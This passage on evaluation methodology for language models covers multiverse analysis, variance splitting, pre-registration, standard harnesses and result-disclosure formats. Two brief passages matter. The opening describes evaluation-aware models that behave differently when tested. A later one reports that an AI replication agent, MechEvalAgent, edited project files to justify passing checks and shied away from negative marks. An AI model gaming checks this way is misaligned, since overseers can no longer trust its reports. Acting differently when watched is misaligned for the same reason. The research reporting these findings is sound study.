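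These controls test whether other vectors have the same effect. They don't show that the intended vector has the effect it is named for, because researchers usually don't know how the model would behave if it believed that nobody was testing it. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to add type hints, a kind of optional annotation, to its Python code during evaluation but not in real use. The researchers therefore knew what the right result was, and steering made the model act as if it were deployed even during an evaluation. This shows that the method can work, but not that it worked on GLM-5 or on Anthropic's models, because a habit that researchers have deliberately trained into a model may be easier to switch off than one that developed by itself.

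## How can a researcher test whether a finding depends on the measurement?

Suppose a researcher finds that model B beats model A by 6 points with one harness, one prompt and 500 items. The lead could reflect the models, the choice of items, or a configuration that happens to suit B. Six steps can help to tell these apart, starting with the cheapest:

1. Repeat the run with the same code and settings. If the gap moves by several points, the researcher should average more runs before trying anything else. If it doesn't move, the result is repeatable but may still contain a constant error, as when Ollama gave the same low score 12 times.
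2. Check the harness against a known result. The researcher can run a model whose score on the benchmark several teams agree on, and read a few dozen replies to see whether the harness marked them correctly. In interpretability, the equivalent is to try the method on a network with a known mechanism, as Makou and colleagues did.
3. Cross the defensible configurations, so that both models answer the same items under every combination of reasonable prompts, scoring methods and settings.
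4. Split the variance, to find out how much of the uncertainty comes from the configurations and how much from the items.
5. Freeze the analysis and confirm the finding on fresh items, which also removes the luck involved in picking a winner.
6. Have someone else rerun the study, preferably from the written description and with their own code.

The order matters, because there is no point in trying 20 prompts with a harness that misreads the answers.

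### Running every combination

In psychology, a multiverse analysis repeats an analysis with every combination of defensible choices. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and reanalysed a published study of 275 women. The study had found that fertility was linked to lower religiosity in single women and higher religiosity in women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to predict the next period, whether a woman who is dating counts as single, and whom to exclude.

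Steegen and colleagues took alternative choices from the same research group's other papers where they could. This gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. The effect was significant at the 5% level in only seven of the remaining 120, including the published analysis. If there were no effect, about six of the 120 would be significant on average.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a similar method at about the same time. The researcher runs all the reasonable analyses, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and marks under each one which choices produced it. A reader can then see if, for example, all the low results share a scoring rule. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from multiverse analysis in this display and in its statistical test of all the results together. The published version, *Specification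 curve analysis* (2020), applies it to three findings about distinctively Black names and about hurricanes with female names. One was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

A joint test is important for benchmarks because the configurations usually share the same items, so a set of items that happens to favour model B could make its lead significant in all of them. To test for this, the researcher could randomly choose items on which to swap the labels A and B, make the same swaps in every configuration, and recompute the whole curve. Repeating this a few thousand times would estimate how often a curve at least this favourable to B would occur if the models were equally good.

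In interpretability, the grid can also include models trained from different random seeds. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia model (14 to 410 million parameters) with nine seeds each. Across seeds and sizes, these heads emerged at about the same point in training, roughly 1,000 steps in, but their position in the network varied more. A claim about when such a head develops is therefore more likely to hold for another seed than a claim about which layer contains it.

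### A hundred prompts for the price of two

Testing every prompt template on every benchmark item can take many answers. With 100 templates and 1,000 items, a researcher would need 100,000 answers from each model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called PromptEval that estimates every template's score from a small fraction of those answers.

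With a budget of 2,000 answers, PromptEval would try each template on 20 items and each item with two templates. It then fits a model in which the probability of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ measures how well the template works and β how hard the item is. If θ is 0.5 and β is −0.5, for instance, the probability is 73%. A template's estimated score combines the actual marks on its 20 items with the predicted probabilities for the other 980. Answers from all the templates help to estimate how hard each item is, so a template that happened to get 20 hard items isn't penalised for it.

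Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the spread of MMLU scores across 100 prompt templates, using about as many model answers as two ordinary runs of the benchmark. They suggest using the median score as a model's typical performance, the 5th percentile for users who know little about writing prompts, and the 95th for experts.

The formula has no term for a template that suits some items but not others. Rewording a question often makes some answers right and others wrong, so the predictions for single items may be inaccurate even when the estimated average for a template is accurate. PromptEval also estimates scores only for the templates that the researcher supplies, and doesn't test whether they were a sensible selection.

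### How to split the variance

If both models answer the same n items under the same k configurations, the variance of the gap between their scores is

2(a/k + b/n + c/(kn))

Here a is the variance from configurations that suit one model better than another, and b is the variance from items that suit one model better than another. The remaining variance, c, comes from items that a model gets right only under some configurations, and from random differences between runs. The 2 appears because both models contribute variance.

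In this example, a = 9, b = 1,600 and c = 400, in squared percentage points. The square root of a is 3, so a configuration typically helps or hurts a particular model by 3 points, beyond its effect on models in general. The square root of b is 40 points, which is much larger because a model scores either 0 or 100 on a single item.

| Configurations | Items | a/k | b/n | c/(kn) | Standard error of the gap |
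|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 500 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 9.0 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 2.6 points |

The last three rows each need 5,000 answers from each model. Using all of those answers on new items barely reduces the error, because with a single configuration it is at least √(2 × 9), or 4.2 points, however many items there are.

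The usual paired error bar would hide this. It depends on how much the difference between the models varies from item to item, so with one configuration and 5,000 items it would be √(2 × 2,000/5,000), or 0.9 points, when the real standard error is 4.3 points. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows this problem using matches from Chatbot Arena judged by language models. With 100 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

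Doubling the number of items helps more than doubling the number of configurations whenever b/n is larger than a/k. With one configuration and the values above, b/n is larger for tests with fewer than about 180 items, so a team with a 30-problem mathematics test should look for more problems before adding configurations. Larger tests also benefit more from extra items if the configuration hardly affects the gap. For a fixed number of answers, the error is smallest when a/k and b/n are equal, and five configurations with 1,000 items come close to that.

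The researcher can estimate a by calculating the gap under each configuration and taking the variance of those gaps, which should be about 2(a + c/n). In the example, the gaps would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This estimate is rough with only a few configurations. With ten, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 3 to 8 points.

Splitting c into its two parts requires repeated runs because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a researcher can't measure a run's noise from that run alone. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* gives an example of why the split is useful. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacies, while their performance varied more from question to question on the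 tables. Repeated runs would therefore probably help more on the fallacies, and extra questions more on the tables.

### What researchers find when they split it

The largest source of variance depends on the task. When Messing tested three models on MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording accounted for only 2.7%. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark scored by language models, the choice of judge and its interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73%, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A larger design with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

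Messing also reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models with six scaffolds. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which makes *a* about 12, close to the invented value above. The leaderboard's own intervals include only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing included variation between tasks and scaffolds, none of the pairs were clearly separated. This calculation is right for someone who wants to know which model is better with scaffolds in general, but a company that will only ever use one scaffold can leave out the variation between scaffolds.

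### Who chooses the grid?

The formula treats the configurations as a random sample of all the reasonable ones, but researchers pick them by hand. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three prompting strategies (a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval) as a sample of common strategies. It is unclear how to draw such a sample at random, or whether these three vary more or less than three randomly chosen strategies would.

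Whoever picks the configurations can therefore make a result look more or less stable. Messing's estimate that prompts account for 2.7% of the variance on MMLU comes from four prompts, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Messing excluded it because it broke a rule that all versions must ask for the same answer format. That seems reasonable, but a researcher who wanted to show that MMLU is unreliable could have kept the fifth prompt and reported 70%.

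A grid can just as easily hide instability if most of its configurations score answers the same way. Suppose model B leads by 10 points when the models write their answers and trails by 2 when the harness compares option probabilities, whatever the prompt. A grid with five configurations of each kind gives an average lead of 4 points and a standard deviation of 6.3. With nine written configurations and one that compares probabilities, the average lead is 8.8 points and the standard deviation is 3.8. With ten written configurations, the standard deviation is zero and the lead seems stable. Parupudi's grid had 24 configurations with written answers and only two that compared option probabilities, so its averages mostly describe written answers.

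*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) combined many benchmarks into one ranking, then added copies of existing benchmarks to the pool. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places when every entry had equal weight, but by only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. A researcher could likewise make near-identical prompts share their weight, so that ten small rewordings don't outweigh one substantially different prompt.

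In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask when a set of options is arbitrary and when one option is better justified than the rest. If a scoring method plainly misses correct answers, including it doesn't test robustness, and the researcher should fix it or leave it out. If two methods measure different things, such as a model's knowledge and whether it follows instructions, their average may measure neither. It is better to report the gap separately for each scoring method and use the variance formula for choices like wording, where the options are interchangeable. Dropping one option at a time and recalculating will also show whether a single prompt accounts for most of the variance.

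### Publishing the plan first

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan can list the configurations, the main comparison and the result that would count as robust. The researcher then can't quietly drop an inconvenient prompt or change the threshold.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a pre-registered study of six models on four safety benchmarks, using direct calls and three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points, the margin Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. The third, which splits a question into parts for several workers, lowered it by 7.3 points. That scaffold often left out the answer options when it passed questions to the workers, so it also changed the format of the test.

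The averages hid large differences between models. On the test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras's registered plan still contained a mistake, because items meant to measure sycophancy turned out not to test safety at all. Gringras added a new benchmark in an addendum and used the original items as a control. Readers can see this change because the plan was public.

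A plan can also leave out the choices that matter most. Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the results, but the main specification curve, with 18 specifications, varied only three: the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable replies. It did not vary the scoring method, although replacing the language-model judge with a search for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. A broader curve with 384 specifications varied nine choices, but Gringras labels it exploratory.

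Pre-registering the configurations to be tested only partly prevents researchers from choosing ones that favor their result. Researchers who have worked with similar models may already know which prompts will give the result they want, and can register those. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a comment on multiverse analysis, warns that stating a hypothesis in advance can even encourage people to construct data that support it. A critic may provide a harder test by adding a few configurations.

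A careful plan also can't make up for a small sample. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score on a scale from 0 (no information about how models differ) to 1 (perfectly reliable). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. It was based on six models and four benchmarks, which are too few to tell whether such a score is useless or very good.

### Error bars for the fresh items

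Good questions are expensive to write, so the set of new ones is often small. Miller calculates how much averaging several answers to each question can make up for this. Under plausible assumptions, the smallest gap that a researcher could detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with 198 questions and one answer to each. Averaging ten answers to each question lowers this to 7.5 points.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, the variance of the question scores is 1/4 at temperature zero or one. Averaging many answers to each question can reduce it to 1/12 at temperature one, but doesn't help at temperature zero, where the model gives the same answer every time.

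MGSM, like DROP, needs a wider error bar because its questions come in groups. It has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. If a model always got all ten versions right or all ten wrong, its 2,500 answers would contain only as much information as 250. The clustered standard error handles this by adding a term for every pair of answers in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

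where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers i and j from the same group. The added term is positive if answers in a group tend to be above or below average together. For Anthropic's models on MGSM, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, as if there were only about 700 independent questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired error bars from a table of item results.

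These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which makes averages roughly normal in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the formulas fail in small samples. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the usual standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 27 out of 30, the interval runs from 79% to 101%. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the questions (the bootstrap) also did poorly.

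For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 74% to 97% for 27 out of 30. When questions came in groups, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. The test favoured that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions. When the simulated data didn't match them, the Bayesian intervals were less accurate but generally still contained the true value at least as often as the usual intervals.

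### Rerunning a study from its code

Researchers can't fully check their own work. Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and says an independent team should repeat the study with a pipeline built using another model. But reviewers rarely have time to rerun a study.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called MechEvalAgent to rerun interpretability studies. They tested it on ten projects written by people and 20 produced by an AI research agent. In ten of its projects, the research agent tried to replicate known results, such as the circuit for indirect object identification. In the other ten, it explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

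MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and works through a list of yes-or-no checks. It compares a project's claims with the recorded results and runs the code. It then repeats the experiments in a fresh session, using the plan and code but not the final report. A separate agent compares the new results with the old ones and allows a deviation of up to 5%. MechEvalAgent also looks for a new model and a new example on which the finding holds.

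More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that as many findings were wrong. Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. The checks also cover code that crashes, repeats itself or serves no purpose. Human reviewers agreed with MechEvalAgent about repeated code in only 30–40% of projects, and the research agent had often fixed its crashes a few steps later.

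Some failures were more serious. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its circuit's quality, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for two reported experiments, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open.

Three of the authors reviewed the projects by hand with the same checklist. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they identified, and 51 others. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. Because only one person reviewed each project, we can't tell how often two reviewers would have agreed.

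MechEvalAgent needs supervision too. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. It also tended to avoid giving negative marks. For the agent-written projects, the same model did the research and the replication, so both could easily contain the same misunderstanding. MechEvalAgent also tests reproducibility much more than robustness. A circuit that appears only when researchers replace activations with zeros could pass, because the rerun would use zeros as well.

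## Would one standard harness solve the problem?

Many of the conflicting scores in earlier chapters arose because teams ran tests with the same name in different ways. If everyone used the same prompts and scoring rules, most of those conflicts would disappear. A fixed protocol would also stop developers from choosing the prompt that suits their own model best.

A shared protocol also settles how each metric is defined. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for two models on the same text, calculated in two ways. Averaged over tokens, it was 10.9 for OPT-6.7B and 5.5 for Llama-2-7B, a ratio of 2.0. Averaged over words, it was 12.3 and 8.8, a ratio of 1.4. The models' predictions were the same both times, but Llama splits the text into more tokens, which lowers its perplexity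 per token.

### The standards that exist

Several candidates for a standard already exist. One of them, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, runs every model on the same inputs with the same code, and gives each task a version number so users can tell when it has changed. It is still in active development. Since July 2025, users have been able to strip out a model's written reasoning before scoring its answer, and the latest version, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, came out in May 2026.

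Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the Stanford harness since June 1, 2026, and will add no new features or leaderboard results. Changes to outside services may break some of its tests. Another harness, Inspect, seems to be gaining users. Developers of the website software Drupal are matching their own tests to Inspect's format, partly because Hugging Face's registration of community benchmarks already builds on it.

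*OLMES* (Gu, 2025) is a documented set of rules for evaluating models. It covers the prompt format, the choice of worked examples, the adjustment of probabilities for length, and the form of the question. The form can differ between models, so small base models can use the cloze format while larger ones get lettered options. In June 2026 the research institute Ai2 introduced *olmo eval* (Ai2, 2026), a newer tool for testing a model repeatedly during development.

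When there are several standards, two teams can each follow a different one and get different scores, as Li and colleagues found when they ran one model through three packages. Agreeing on a single package would determine which score is official, but it wouldn't show which score is the better measure.

### What a standard can get wrong

A standard harness produces only one of the scores that reasonable configurations would give. Adding benchmark items doesn't remove the error that comes from using a single configuration. If ten teams all use the same one, they will all find about the same gap between two models, and their agreement will look like confirmation even if the gap is wrong.

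Zhang and colleagues, who study agent scaffolds, say that using the same scaffold for every model is one valid way to compare them, but that the ranking then holds only for that scaffold. They prefer disclosing the scaffold to standardizing it, because any standard scaffold contains design choices that help some models more than others. They also don't expect adding more benchmarks to solve the problem, since the scaffold's effects may not cancel out.

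Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) also found two such faults in lm-evaluation-harness. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they left Google's Gemma models out of their perplexity results because the way the harness moves through long texts gives unreliable values for those models. They also dropped the PAWS benchmark because its ranking of models correlated negatively with the rankings from 23 of 24 other benchmarks, which they blame on the harness's unusual prompt. Everyone who runs PAWS with that prompt will probably get a similarly strange ranking.

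### Checking a harness against published scores

Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, show the benefits and drawbacks of a fixed protocol. They built diffusion language models, which start from a blank text and can fill in its tokens in any order. To compare these with four rival models, they wrote their own harness and used the same decoding rules for every model. They then compared the scores they measured for the rivals with 18 scores that the rivals' developers had published.

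The median difference was about 2 points, which is good evidence that the harness has no serious general fault. But two coding results differed by more than 13 points:

| Model and test | Published | Common protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 57.9% | 44.5% |
| Dream-Coder-7B, MBPP | 75.9% | 62.4% |

Xue and colleagues attribute both gaps to differences in how the answers were generated or processed afterwards. Dream-7B's developers, for instance, sampled tokens at random and cleaned up the model's code with a separate program before testing it. The Dream-Coder comparison has another problem, because the model's developers used 378 MBPP problems and Xue and colleagues used 500. On MBPP+, which has harder tests and 378 problems, the common protocol gave Dream-Coder 3.5 points more than its developers had reported.

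One of the paper's comparisons depends heavily on the protocol. The new model, dQwen3.5-9B, scored 64.0% on HumanEval after the shorter of two training runs. That is 19.5 points above Dream-7B's score under the common protocol, but only 6.1 points above Dream-7B's published score. Using the published score may be unfair to dQwen3.5-9B, which might also have scored higher with settings tuned for it. But Xue and colleagues chose the common protocol themselves, so the 19.5-point lead may be unfair to Dream-7B.

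Xue and colleagues also tried a second prompt format on MBPP, which marks code with an ordinary code block. In the harness's default format, dQwen3.5-2B beats CoDA by 0.4 points, or two problems. In the second format, CoDA leads by 2.6 points, so dQwen3.5-2B would outperform it on five of seven benchmarks instead of the six the paper claims. The overall pattern of results stays the same, as Xue and colleagues say, but the smallest models gained the most from the second format, so the default puts them at a disadvantage.

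### Letting each model use its best settings

The opposite approach is to test each model with the settings that suit it best. This gives a better idea of what a model can do, and it can change the score a lot. Zhang and colleagues' paper on scaffolds lists Grok 4 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Agent and at 72–75% with its developer's own scaffold.

But evaluators rarely put the same effort into every model. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts of differing quality on its own model, as in the earlier winner's curse example, and only one on an equally good rival. With that example's numbers, its model will appear to lead by about 8 points. Retesting on fresh questions would remove the part of that lead due to luck, but 3.8 points would remain because the developer never looked for a better prompt for the rival.

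A partial remedy is to try the same list of settings on every model and choose the best for each using questions that don't count towards the final score. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this on a small scale. They tested each instruction-tuned model with and without a chat template on validation questions, then used whichever worked better on the test questions. But a shared list can still favour one model if the person who wrote it had that model in mind. Scores at the best settings are also more useful to a company that will tune its prompts than to someone who simply types in a question.

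### Training every model for the test

Identical prompts don't correct for differences in training. One model may score higher than another because it saw far more material like the benchmark's questions during training, without being more capable in general. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt therefore gave every model the same training on such material before testing it, a method they call train-before-test.

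They used 61 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's training questions for five passes, using LoRA. For each pair, they tried three learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step, and kept the version that did best on validation questions. They scored the resulting 1,464 models on the test questions with lm-evaluation-harness.

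They then measured how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed. The extra training raised the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs they ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the largest outlier, a question-answering test called NQ-Open, the average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

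The extra training might have created this agreement artificially, for example by favoring models that respond well to LoRA, but the results for base models count against that. Their perplexity on ordinary text before the extra training predicted their rankings afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, whose earlier tuning tends to make them worse at predicting ordinary text.

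The 0.76 figure probably depends on the choice of models. The largest had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and benchmarks agree more easily on the order of very unequal models. The team also excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve with training. All the benchmarks were run in one harness, so the figure doesn't show whether the rankings would hold in another. They might, since a model trained on the expected answer format is less likely to lose points over it.

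However, train-before-test doesn't measure how well a model works as released. A model that follows instructions well without extra training gets little credit for it, even though a user may want exactly that. The method is meant as a measure of *potential*, to use alongside ordinary tests. It suits a company that plans to train a model further for its own task. It is hard to apply to many newer benchmarks, which come without training questions, or to commercial models that outsiders can't easily fine-tune.

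### Publishing the settings and the answers

Evaluators can publish what they did, whichever protocol they use. Li and colleagues propose a template for disclosing the configuration, called a GRID card. Zhang and colleagues want reports of agent results to describe the scaffold, including how it builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. They recommend that comparisons either keep the scaffold the same or vary it deliberately and report how much the scores change.

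Every Eval Ever is a shared file format for evaluation results. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* dates it to February 2026. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for every item, or the full record of tool calls for an agent. Converters produce these files from the logs of lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect. By May 2026 the public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The collection keeps conflicting results side by side, such as the different MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B from different harnesses. OpenEval is a similar project that organises its data by item.

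Item records can reveal problems that a list of settings would miss. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared each answer's score with HELM's published records. On one test, both runs used the same HELM recipe but had no questions in common, because the software that prepares the data had changed the order of the rows. On another, the published answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score. With item records, readers can also make paired comparisons or apply another scoring rule to the saved answers, but they can't find out how the model would have answered a different prompt.

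### How many developers comply?

Very few public results include even the basic settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 results, each for one model on one measure of a benchmark. They looked for the temperature and token limit, plus a few extra details for agents. At least one of these was missing from 96.5% of the results. Results for agents never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a model's score on a benchmark, outside evaluators gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave none.

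These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. They include only settings recorded in the database in a machine-readable form, so they may miss a temperature given in a report or in published code. OpenAI, for example, released evaluation code for gpt-oss that includes the temperature. But someone comparing thousands of results can't look up each setting by hand.

Most scores also can't be compared between developers and outsiders, because only the developer or only outsiders had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the results differed by more than 5%. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but some may be due to random variation, which Reuel and colleagues don't allow for, and they use the same threshold for every test. On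 a 30-problem mathematics test whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points almost half the time.

A shared format doesn't guarantee complete records. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete ones because strict requirements would have excluded many existing results. Only 23% of their records include the temperature when each of the 31 source formats counts equally. Evaluators who use one of the three supported harnesses have little excuse for omitting it, because the converters work from logs that those harnesses already save. A developer with a private harness would first have to write a converter, and has less reason to do so if the unreported settings make its model look good.
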